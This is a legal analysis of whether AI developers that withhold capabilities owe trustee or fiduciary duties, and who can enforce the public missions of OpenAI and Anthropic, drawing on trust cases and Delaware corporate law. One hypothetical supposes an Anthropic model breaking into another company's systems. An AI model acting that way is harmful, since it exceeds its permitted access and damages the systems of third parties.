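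2. Which documents? Accounts and lists of assets show what the trustee did with the money and needn't reveal why it favoured one person over another. The *Londonderry* rule therefore didn't protect them. If Vadim had asked for minutes explaining payments to his father's colleagues, he would probably have failed.
3. What safeguards? Other Lukoil executives were beneficiaries too, and they had an interest in privacy. The first judge had ordered Rosewood to give the information in confidence to independent accountants. A court can also black out parts of a document or make the recipient promise to use it only for a stated purpose.

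The Privy Council sent the case back to the Isle of Man for a judge to settle the details. Vadim had brought the claim in June 1999, and it had taken nearly four years to establish that a court could consider his request. The approach is fair to everyone involved, but it is slow and expensive for a beneficiary who can't predict the result.

### What a settlor can take away

The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, starts from a duty to inform. Under section 813, trustees must keep "qualified beneficiaries" reasonably informed about the trust and tell them the facts they need to protect their interests. The term covers people who could receive money now and those who would be next in line. Trustees must:

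- tell them within 60 days that the trust exists, once nobody can revoke it, and who set it up;
- give them a copy of the deed on request;
- send a report at least once a year to those who could receive money now, covering the trust's assets, debts, income, payments and the trustee's own pay;
- answer reasonable requests for information promptly.

This gives most beneficiaries a stronger right than *Schmidt* does, because the trustee has to supply the basic facts without a court order. But the drafters let each state decide whether settlors could remove the main duties, and many states have weakened those protections.

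Delaware, which hasn't adopted the code, lets a settlor keep beneficiaries uninformed for a period. A deed might keep a son from learning about the trust until he turns 35 or his parents die. Settlors use these "silent trusts" because they fear that a teenager who knows about a fortune will stop working. But a person who doesn't know a trust exists can't object if the trustee mismanages it. The deed can appoint a representative to receive information for the son, which solves much of the problem if the representative is independent of the trustee.

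English law sets a minimum that no deed can remove. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), a deed excused trustees from liability for any loss unless they had caused it by "actual fraud". Lord Justice Millett upheld the clause, even for gross negligence, but held that a trust can't exist without an "irreducible core of obligations", which includes a duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries. vLex's *Beneficiaries' Rights To The Disclosure Of Trust Documents*, a briefing on Jersey law, adds the trustee's duty to account for how it has run the trust. The minimum is low, since a careless trustee with a well-drafted deed may owe no compensation.

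### Someone has to be able to sue

A trustee's duties have little effect if nobody can enforce them. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left money to the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he chose. The bishop was willing to carry out her wishes, but her relatives challenged the gift and won. The judge, Sir William Grant, held that there "must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance", a rule lawyers call the beneficiary principle. He was also concerned that the purpose was too vague for a court to tell whether the bishop had kept to it.

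Charities are the main exception, because they serve the public and a public official can enforce their purposes. Some places also allow purpose trusts that aren't charitable. Bermuda has done so since 1989, which allowed the Formosa founders to set up their second trust.

| Kind of trust | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private trust for people | Any beneficiary, including someone who might receive a payment | They must know about the trust and find evidence |
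| Charitable trust | The attorney general, and in England also the Charity Commission | The official may lack staff or interest |
| Purpose trust in the Cayman Islands | An enforcer appointed for the trust | The enforcer may be a friend of the trustee |
| Purpose trust under the Uniform Trust Code | A person named in the deed or chosen by a court | Nobody may ask the court to choose one |

A patient at a charitable hospital usually can't sue its trustees, even though the charity exists to help patients. American courts make an exception for people with a "special interest", such as members of a small group the charity serves. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the settlor of a charitable trust can sue too. In England, an interested person can sue with the Charity Commission's permission. These limits protect charities from excessive lawsuits, but they leave the public dependent on an official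 who can decline to act.

Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the beneficiary principle was always a way to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. She sees the growth of purpose trusts as a response to limits in the old rule, since people want to provide for pets, frozen human remains and, most likely, AI companions after they die. An AI companion is an extreme case because it can't go to court or complain if the trustee spends the money on something else.

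Crawford's account fits the judge's demand in *Morice* for "somebody", but it explains his concern about vagueness less well. Naming an enforcer for a trust devoted to "benevolence" wouldn't help much, because the enforcer couldn't show that any particular payment was wrong.

She also warns that purpose trusts push aside people with rights of their own and concentrate power in trustees. She would rename them, impose stricter duties and more oversight on their trustees, and limit how long they last and how much money they can tie up. Oversight is probably the most important change, because an enforcer with no stake in the fund may not bother to read the accounts every year, while a beneficiary who stands to lose money has a reason to. Paying the enforcer would help, but not if the trustee sets the fee or can choose the enforcer's replacement.

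## Is a developer that withholds a capability in the position of a trustee?

A developer that withholds a capability has something like a trustee's power over other people, but the law gives it almost none of a trustee's duties. Courts impose those duties on someone who has undertaken to put the interests of a definite person or group first, and developers haven't undertaken to do that for the people they turn away. Even if a court treated a developer as a trustee, a rejected applicant could insist on a fair decision but not on access to the model.

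Trustees are fiduciaries, as are doctors, lawyers and company directors. Most people who compare developers to trustees argue for fiduciary duties in general, and don't claim that a developer literally runs a trust.

### Why the comparison appeals

Anthropic alone decided which organisations could first use Mythos. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, sees such choices as a sign that access to AI may split into two tiers. A hospital in the lower tier has a lot to lose, and it can't check how Anthropic chose because it sees neither the other applications nor the company's risk assessment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) objects that private firms make such decisions "behind closed doors, on schedules the public does not set".

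Developers also claim to act for everyone. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The year before, Sam Altman had told an interviewer that "the only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole". *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) contrasts his remark with the company's later turn to investors. A company that describes itself as a fiduciary has little ground to object when others take the word literally.

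Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain why the law imposes fiduciary duties. People rely on specialists whose work they can't judge, and they can't write a contract that covers every choice the specialist will face. The law fills the gaps with duties of loyalty and care, and a court can review the specialist's conduct afterwards. This reasoning fits a developer's customers quite well, but it fits a rejected applicant poorly, because the applicant has no contract with the developer and hasn't entrusted anything to it.

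### What a court would look for

Anthropic built its Mythos model itself, and nobody gave it the model to hold for hospitals. A hospital therefore couldn't claim that the company is a trustee as defined in *Snell's Equity* (2022), an English legal textbook.

Some fiduciary duties don't depend on a trust, and the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Elder Advocates of Alberta Society* (2011) sets out a test for them. Alberta paid for the medical care of people in nursing homes, and the residents paid a charge for housing and meals. A group of about 12,500 residents sued, claiming that the province had set the charge too high so that they would subsidise their own medical care. They argued that Alberta owed them a fiduciary duty because they were old, ill and dependent. Outside established categories such as trustee and lawyer, a claimant must show that:

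1. the other side undertook to act in the claimant's best interests;
2. the claimant belongs to a definite group that is vulnerable to the other side's control;
3. the other side's use of its power could harm a legal or substantial practical interest of the claimant.

The court threw out the fiduciary claim before trial but let the residents continue trying to recover the money on other grounds. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that a claimant must point to a "forsaking" of everyone else's interests. Alberta had never promised that, since it had to divide limited money among many groups. The residents' vulnerability came from their age and illness, not from their relationship with the province.

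The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it is stricter with governments than with companies. But its reasoning weakens the hospitals' case. They were vulnerable to cyberattacks long before Mythos existed, so Anthropic's choice of customers didn't cause that vulnerability. A hospital could reply that developers have made attacks easier by building such models. That is a reasonable complaint, but creating a danger is a matter for negligence law, and it doesn't show that the developer promised loyalty.

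OpenAI's charter looks more like an undertaking, because it uses the word "fiduciary". The difficulty is that the duty is owed to "humanity". In 1986 an English court refused to uphold a trust that a county council had tried to set up for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire, partly because a class of about 2.5 million people was too large to be workable. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty to all of humanity could constrain OpenAI at all.

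OpenAI may also be moving away from the promise. Latsonas, writing in August 2026, treats the charter as current, but Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* reports that the principles OpenAI published in 2026 omit the promise. A court would be reluctant to find a binding undertaking in a statement the company can rewrite whenever it likes.

### Four theories and the access they offer

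Other theories avoid the problem with "humanity" by choosing a smaller group of beneficiaries or by treating the government as the trustee.

| Theory | Who owes the duty | To whom | Access it could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duties to users | The company that controls an AI assistant | People who use it over a long period | Notice of important changes, with reasons, and outside review of the company's systems |
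| Information fiduciaries | Companies that collect personal data | Their users | Some control over how the company uses the data |
| Government as trustee | The state | Citizens | Fair treatment when officials decide who gets a model |
| Public trust doctrine | The state | The public | A right to challenge how the state manages a shared resource |

#### Duties to users

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a developer makes its undertaking through the design of its product. An assistant that shows concern for its users and invites them to confide in it encourages them to rely on the company behind it, regardless of the terms of service. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists adds that users can't take their history with one assistant to a competitor, which makes leaving harder.

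Lange applies four duties to developers:

- Loyalty: a developer must not let its interest in keeping people engaged shape the assistant at their expense.
- Care: it must look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice, such as growing dependence or delusion.
- Candour: it must tell users about important changes in advance and explain them.
- Good faith: it must not remake the assistant to fit its own idea of what is good for users, even if that idea is correct.

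A developer can breach these duties without hurting anyone. Lange compares such a developer to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest influenced the decision.

Under Lange's proposals, if a developer said monitoring for harm was too expensive, outside reviewers with no commercial ties to it would see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and could publish what they found. The developer would also keep records of its reasons for decisions that affect users. But Lange presents these as changes companies should make to how they work, and leaves aside individual legal remedies.

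The theory does little for people who want a withheld capability. If a developer quietly made its public model worse at security questions, candour would require it to tell its users, but good faith would let it keep the restriction if the real reason was to prevent abuse. The developer would owe nothing to a hospital that has never used the restricted model, because the hospital isn't a user. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose similar duties for AI that interprets brain signals, and those duties also protect only the user.

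Lange's argument is most convincing for companionship apps and for assistants that people consult about their health or personal lives. It is much weaker for a hacking tool that a company sells to security teams, who can judge the tool for themselves and don't expect it to care about them.

#### Information fiduciaries

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they collect, as doctors do to patients and lawyers do to clients. For an AI developer, these duties would cover users' conversations and could reduce outsiders' access to records. A legal duty of confidentiality to users would have strengthened OpenAI's objection to giving the New York Times 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

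Khan and Pozen (2019) argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the information fiduciary model could cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems, and only by weakening directors' duties to shareholders, the principles of fiduciary law, or both (quoted in Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, 2021). A company that makes its money from watching people has a strong reason not to be loyal to them. Khan and Pozen also fear that the fiduciary label would encourage complacency about the companies' power and lead lawmakers to abandon stronger regulation.

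Balkin replied in 2020 that the duties would work alongside competition and privacy law, and that directors must make a company obey the law even when this costs shareholders money. Tuch also defends the model against the shareholder objection, and both seem right. A bank that manages family trusts has shareholders too, and they can't sue the directors for putting the families first where the law requires it. But this answer works only if a legislature or court has imposed the duty. If the duty rests on the company's own promise, shareholders have much more room to object when keeping it becomes expensive.

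The worry about complacency is harder to dismiss, because a developer could appoint a panel to review refused applications, call itself a trustee, and argue that it no longer needs outside auditors. Lange similarly warns that companies might claim to meet their duties through measures that leave the basic conflict of interest in place.

#### The government as trustee

In 1689 John Locke wrote that the legislature holds its power in trust, calling it "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". This idea has become relevant to AI because American officials now influence who gets the most capable models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the question of who gets access is moving out of open politics and into national security. If officials hold their power over access in trust, a citizen might demand that they use it fairly.

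Courts have mostly rejected such claims. McLachlin wrote in *Elder Advocates* that a government owes no fiduciary duty "to the public as a whole", and that access to a benefit scheme is not enough by itself to create one. A place on a list of approved users looks very much like such a benefit. The main Canadian exception is the Crown's duty to Indigenous peoples over their land, which exists partly because their interest in the land didn't come from the government. A hospital seeking access to a model has no comparable prior claim to it.

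*Tito v Waddell*, an English case about the Pacific island of Banaba, shows that even an official promise of a "trust" may not help. LawTeacher's *Tito v Waddell (No 2) [1977] Ch 106* (2019) explains that a British company mined phosphate there under a licence from the Crown. When the islanders refused to sell or lease more land, the Crown took the land. The Crown was supposed to hold the payments "on trust" for the islanders and restore the land after the mining. It used some of the money to buy another island and moved them there.

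The islanders went to court over both the money and the land. After hearings that began in April 1975, Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them on the trust. According to the Law Reports' *Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others (No. 2)* (1977), he found only a trust "in the higher sense", a governmental obligation that courts don't enforce, and not one "in the lower sense", which they do. He suggested that the government could make a voluntary payment, which left the islanders dependent on its goodwill. According to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, a minister answered that the government had long intended to help them, subject to the outcome of the case.

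The islanders lost even though they had a statute, a sum of money, a definite community and the word "trust". The case matters most for claims against officials, because a private developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that its obligations were governmental. Someone whom officials kept off a list would probably do better with ordinary administrative law, which lets courts overturn official decisions that are unlawful or irrational.

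#### The public trust doctrine

American states hold some natural resources for the public. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the Supreme Court held that Illinois couldn't permanently hand over the bed of Chicago's harbour to a railway company. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), environmental groups challenged Los Angeles for taking water from the streams that feed Mono Lake. The city had state permits, but California's Supreme Court held that the state could revise them and had to consider the harm to the lake. State regulators, not the court, decided how much water the lake should get, and in 1994 they limited the city's share.

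The public trust doctrine would appeal to someone refused access to a model because it doesn't require a small class of beneficiaries, any member of the public can sue under it in California, and the public's interest can limit rights that the state has already granted to someone else. But courts have applied it mainly to waters and shorelines, which no company created. To apply it to a model, a court would have to treat privately built software as a public resource, and the developer would object that this took its property without payment.

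The writing that developers used to build their models has millions of authors, many with their own copyrights, and it never belonged to the state. This weakens the argument supporters could make that developers are trustees because they built their models from the public's writing. A model that a government paid for and owned would be a better candidate for a trust.

### Beneficiaries who endanger one another

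In a family trust, paying for a daughter's surgery leaves less money for her brother. Sharing a dangerous tool creates a worse conflict, because if one hospital leaks it, another could be attacked. If the trust is for "humanity", its beneficiaries also include criminals who would like to use the tool.

Trust law requires a trustee to be impartial when beneficiaries' interests conflict. Benthall and Shekman explain that a trustee may still favour one beneficiary over another, as long as self-interest or favouritism doesn't influence the decision. A developer could therefore refuse nearly any applicant and remain impartial, provided it honestly feared a leak.

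A deeper problem comes from McLachlin's account of loyalty, in which she quotes the legal scholar Paul Finn's view that the purpose of the fiduciary principle "is not to mediate between interests" but to put one side first. A developer deciding who can safely have a hacking tool is mostly mediating between people who want protection and people whom a leak would harm. In this respect, its job is closer to a licensing authority's than to a trustee's.

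Trustees also can't normally profit from their position unless the trust's terms allow it. Anthropic sells Mythos and uses it in its own security product, so a strict version of the rule could require it to give those profits to the beneficiaries. Hardly anyone proposes this, and few investors would fund a model on such terms. People who call developers trustees usually want only a few of a trustee's duties to apply. Selecting duties this way is sensible when drafting a new law, but it makes for a weak argument that existing law already applies.

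OpenAI has accepted a rule that partly resolves the conflict with shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain, its directors must consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Refusing a hospital access because of the risk of misuse would probably be such a decision. The directors could not then refuse for the stockholders' financial benefit, but the mission is so broad that they could still defend either granting or refusing access.

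### A hospital network asks for the model

Suppose a network of 14 rural hospitals wants to use a withheld cyber-defence model to check its patient-record software. It applies to the developer's trusted-access programme and gets a one-line refusal. The network sues, and a court generously rules that the developer is a trustee and that the beneficiaries are organisations that run critical services, a definite group that includes the network.

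The network could now insist that the developer give its application proper consideration. If the developer's software had automatically rejected the application because rural hospitals weren't on a list of known names, the developer would have to look at it again and find out the relevant facts.

The network could also ask for information. Under the approach in *Schmidt v Rosewood*, a judge could order the developer to disclose its selection criteria and how many organisations had received access. The judge might let it withhold their names for security reasons. But the network probably couldn't get the notes of the meeting where the developer rejected it, because trustees can usually keep their reasons private.

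The network's best chance would be evidence that the developer acted for an improper purpose. An email proposing to refuse any hospital that bought a rival's security software would probably be enough for a court to cancel the decision. But the court wouldn't let the network search the developer's files for such an email without some grounds for suspicion.

Even then, the court would normally send the application back to the developer, which could reject it again for a good reason, such as night staff at three of the hospitals sharing passwords. If the developer ignored that problem, the hospitals already using the model might sue it. The beneficiaries also couldn't take control of the model by acting together, because some would surely refuse.

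The developer would also have written most of the rules it applies. In a family trust, the settlor sets the purpose and someone else usually carries it out, so a judge can compare the trustee's decision with the settlor's aims. Here the developer does both, and if its terms reserve "sole discretion" and describe the programme's purpose vaguely, a judge has little to compare its refusal with.

After years in court, the network would have won the right to have its application reconsidered, but Anthropic's rules already let a refused applicant try again after seven days. The lawsuit's advantage is that a judge could cancel a dishonest or careless decision, though the model would probably be out of date by then.

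### What legislators could borrow

A legislature could impose the useful duties directly. Under *Elder Advocates*, a court will find a fiduciary duty in a statute only if the language is clear, and lawmakers have written such language before. Benthall and Shekman note that the EU's 2022 Data Governance Act requires some services that handle people's data on their behalf to act in those people's best interests.

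For withheld capabilities, the statute should begin by stating the purpose of a trusted-access programme, such as helping defenders repair their systems while keeping the tool away from attackers. A reviewer could then judge the developer against a purpose that the developer hadn't written itself. Three duties could follow from that purpose.

When the developer refused an applicant, it would record at the time its reasons, the criteria and evidence it used, the person responsible and any commercial interest it had in the result. This departs from the *Londonderry* rule, but a company vetting other organisations has less need for secrecy than a family's trustees do. To avoid teaching impostors how to pass its checks, the developer might give the applicant only a short reason, such as weak login security, and keep the full record available for review.

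A reviewer would then check that the developer had used its power for a proper purpose. The developer could withhold a capability because of the risk of misuse or theft, or a shortage of computing power, but not to protect its own product, punish a critic or please a politician. When an applicant competes with the developer, the law could borrow Lange's idea of separating teams with conflicting aims and keep sales staff out of the decision. The reviewer wouldn't reassess how dangerous the applicant was, because the developer would usually know more about the model.

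The law would also name an enforcer who could read the full records, demand missing ones and order a new decision within weeks. Applicants, who have a motive to seek a review, could start one, and the enforcer, who has access to the records, would have to finish it. Developers could fund the enforcer through a fee, but they shouldn't choose the person or set the salary.

Officials who influence which customers get access shouldn't choose the enforcer either. If a government asked a developer to refuse a customer, the developer would have to record the request, and the enforcer would need security clearance to examine it. Otherwise a developer could avoid review by saying that the government had objected.

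The hospital network would do much better under this law than under the law of trusts. It could learn within weeks that shared passwords were the problem, fix them and apply again. If it was really refused because of its choice of security software, the enforcer could find that in the record without a lawsuit.

The scheme would cost more for programmes that also admit individuals, because thousands of people might apply. The enforcer could review every complaint from an organisation but only a sample of those from individuals. Khan and Pozen's warning also applies, since lawmakers might treat fair vetting as a substitute for safety audits, even though an enforcer learns very little about a model's safety from reading rejection letters. A developer could also avoid the duties by keeping a capability in-house, because it would then have no applicants to refuse. If vetting became too burdensome,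 fewer defenders might have access than before the law.

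## Who can enforce the public missions of OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a duty to benefit humanity into their corporate documents, but members of the public can't sue to enforce it. Anthropic shareholders who together own $2 million of its shares can sue its directors for neglecting the mission. OpenAI's nonprofit parent can replace the company's directors, and two state attorneys general supervise the parent. These arrangements let a few people see some safety records but give outsiders almost no way to test or use a model.

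### What the directors owe

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Section 365 of the Delaware Code (*Public Benefit Corporations*) requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

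But under the same section, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A rural hospital that can't get a defensive model may be the kind of organisation Anthropic's mission should help, but the company's directors owe it no duty.

Directors also satisfy the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision and avoid a result that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test resembles the lenient one American courts apply to directors' ordinary business decisions. A board that read a worrying risk assessment and released the model anyway would nearly always satisfy it.

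Even directors who fail this test may not have to pay damages. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, failing to balance the interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, so a successful suit would probably end with an order to make the decision again.

At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its mission. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of that progress. But the board picks the standards, and the law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. The lack of a publication requirement matters less at Anthropic, because anyone can now buy a share and receive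 the statement.

### Who can sue over the mission

Under section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the company's outstanding shares, individually or together. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 therefore made an enormous difference. Reuters had earlier put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, in a report carried by The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Two per cent of that is $30 billion, but this figure overstates the old threshold. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* explains, the valuation included employees' stock options and restricted shares, whereas section 367 counts only outstanding shares. The Tech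 Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83.

| Basis of the calculation | Shares needed | Their value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent, counting options and restricted shares, at $83 | about 360 million | $30 billion |
| 2 per cent of outstanding shares, at $83 | about 265 million | $22 billion |
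| Listed company, at the offer price of $83 | 24,097 | $2 million |
| Listed company, at the first trade of $111.50 | 17,938 | $2 million |

Under the old rule, even a founder could not have sued alone. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon and Google each owned enough to sue alone, but both sell Anthropic cloud computing and had little reason to complain that it was growing too fast. Now a thousand people with 25 shares each could sue together.

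They would still face other obstacles. Someone who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the company made the disputed decision, so a person who bought shares in November couldn't use this kind of suit to challenge Anthropic's choice of the first Mythos users in April. Delaware courts have also decided hardly any balancing cases, so the outcome is hard to predict.

OpenAI's investors remain subject to the 2 per cent rule while the company stays private. Its nonprofit parent and Microsoft could each sue because each held roughly a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring, but a former employee with a few million dollars of shares could not.

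### What shareholders can inspect

A separate Delaware rule, section 220 of the state's corporation law, gives any stockholder, even one with a single share, a right to inspect some of the company's books and records. The stockholder must make a written demand for a proper purpose, and one who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes, to order the inspection.

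Shareholders have used this right to investigate safety failures. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell. A stockholder obtained records showing that the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let his lawsuit proceed, because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. Boeing's shareholders also used section 220 to get records about the 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes, and settled their suit for $237.5 million.

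Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. Stockholders can now mainly get formal documents, such as financial statements, minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials directors received in connection with action they took. To get anything else, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

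Suppose an Anthropic model breaks into another company's systems in 2027, and an investor with one share has evidence that the directors ignored warnings. She could ask for the minutes of the board's safety and risk committee. If the board had approved the model's release, she could also ask for the risk assessment it read beforehand. But if managers approved the release and told the board afterwards, Anthropic could argue that the assessment wasn't connected to any board action. She probably couldn't get engineers' messages or the raw incident logs. The model's weights aren't on the list of records she can request, and she wouldn't need them to investigate the directors.

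Anthropic could also make her keep the documents confidential. She could use them to prepare a lawsuit, but she couldn't simply post them online.

The $2 million threshold doesn't apply to a suit claiming that directors failed to oversee the company, because that isn't a balancing suit. Such a suit is still hard to win, because Delaware courts mostly hold directors liable for ignoring breaches of the law and are reluctant to second-guess directors who took a lawful risk. California's SB 53 helps plaintiffs by requiring developers to follow their published safety frameworks. A board that knew of repeated breaches of its framework and did nothing would have ignored violations of the law as well as a danger.

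Directors can examine any of the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role, a much broader right of inspection than stockholders have. The power to choose directors is therefore more useful for gaining access than the power to sue them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave most of the power to enforce its public mission to a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit corporation law allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's solution, a special class of shares that lets trustees elect a growing number of directors.

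The Trust now holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share pays nothing and never expires. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine of a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

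The co-founders hold a separate Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, which gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. They could defeat a public shareholder proposal that Anthropic publish its incident logs even if every other shareholder supported it. Lichtenberg adds that the Class F share follows the public's votes if most founders can't agree, and disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

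Anthropic's registration statement gives the Trust no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the filing that lets the trustees dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the structure just before the listing, reports that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This notice is the closest the Trust comes to having a right over the models. It would give the trustees time to object through their directors, but it wouldn't let them examine the model.

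#### Who can overrule or sue the trustees?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage from the 2023 account that named two possible enforcers, Anthropic itself and any group of stockholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough. The account didn't specify the size of the stake or the length of time.

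It also explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers. loops later found no such override in the company's certificate, which required the Trust's own consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

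Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the structure protects the Trust better from outside investors than from the founders and employees whose work the Trust is meant to oversee.

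A vacant seat on Anthropic's board shows how weak enforcement is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and by 7 October the trustees hadn't replaced him. The Trust's directors then held only three of the six occupied seats, and according to loops, Amodei could break a tie as chief executive. The possible claimants against the trustees were the company, whose chief executive benefited from the vacancy, and large investors, who might have preferred it. Members of the public could complain but couldn't make the trustees fill the seat.

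Delaware's attorney general might argue that Anthropic's Trust is charitable because it is meant to benefit humanity, which would give the state a role in enforcing it. Anthropic could reply that the Trust also has to respect stockholders' interests and that its only asset is a share with no economic value. The attorney general's argument is untested, and I wouldn't rely on it.

#### How much is the Trust worth?

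Defenders of Anthropic's trust can point out that the company's founders let people with no financial stake choose most of the board, whereas founders who sell shares to the public often keep control for themselves. The 2023 account defends the stockholders' override as a "failsafe" against trustees who misuse their position. That concern is fair, since nobody elects the trustees and they choose their own successors. The Reuters report in The Standard adds that directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share.

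The critics' best argument is that the Trust has yet to prove its independence in a serious dispute. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. None of the current trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that among the expertise it wants in trustees.

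The Trust is probably most useful against outside pressure. If shareholders demanded the release of a dangerous model and the founders resisted, the trustees could support the founders with four board seats. If the founders themselves wanted to release the model, the trustees would have to confront the people who created the Trust and who may be able to overrule it with their employees' help.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

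OpenAI's mission has an enforcer that Anthropic's lacks, because a charity controls the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation. The foundation can appoint and remove all the corporation's directors.

Delaware's attorney general set out the terms of a "statement of no objection" to the restructuring, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Several of the concessions concern information and control:

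- The Foundation's safety committee can do more than review models. It can require safeguards and stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

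The notice requirement in the last of these covers changes to the boards or voting rights. It wouldn't by itself entitle the attorney general to learn about a dangerous new model or see its test results.

Formally, the Foundation is stronger than Anthropic's Trust, because it controls every board seat and its committee can intervene in a particular release. Its weakness is that largely the same people have run the Foundation and the company. The terms required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year, but the rest could serve on both. A director who approved a launch at the company might then have to judge, for the charity, whether it was too early.

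The attorneys general can act if the Foundation doesn't. Without waiting for a lawsuit, California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is following its purposes and order any person or company to testify under oath and produce papers. This power is older than the AI industry and focuses on documents and money, so it would support a demand for the safety committee's minutes much better than a demand for a model.

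An outsider can ask the attorney general to use this power, or to let them sue in the state's name as a "relator". He can refuse either request, though his November 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's safety incidents suggests that he is willing to press the company.

No charity controls Anthropic, so this supervision doesn't apply to its mission. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke any corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but that is too drastic to be a realistic threat against a large operating company.

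### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission without an attorney general. He helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million before falling out with its other leaders. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and others in federal court in California. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust because he gave them on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public. He argued that its leaders had broken that trust by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI denied making any such promise and accused him of trying to harm a competitor of his own AI company.

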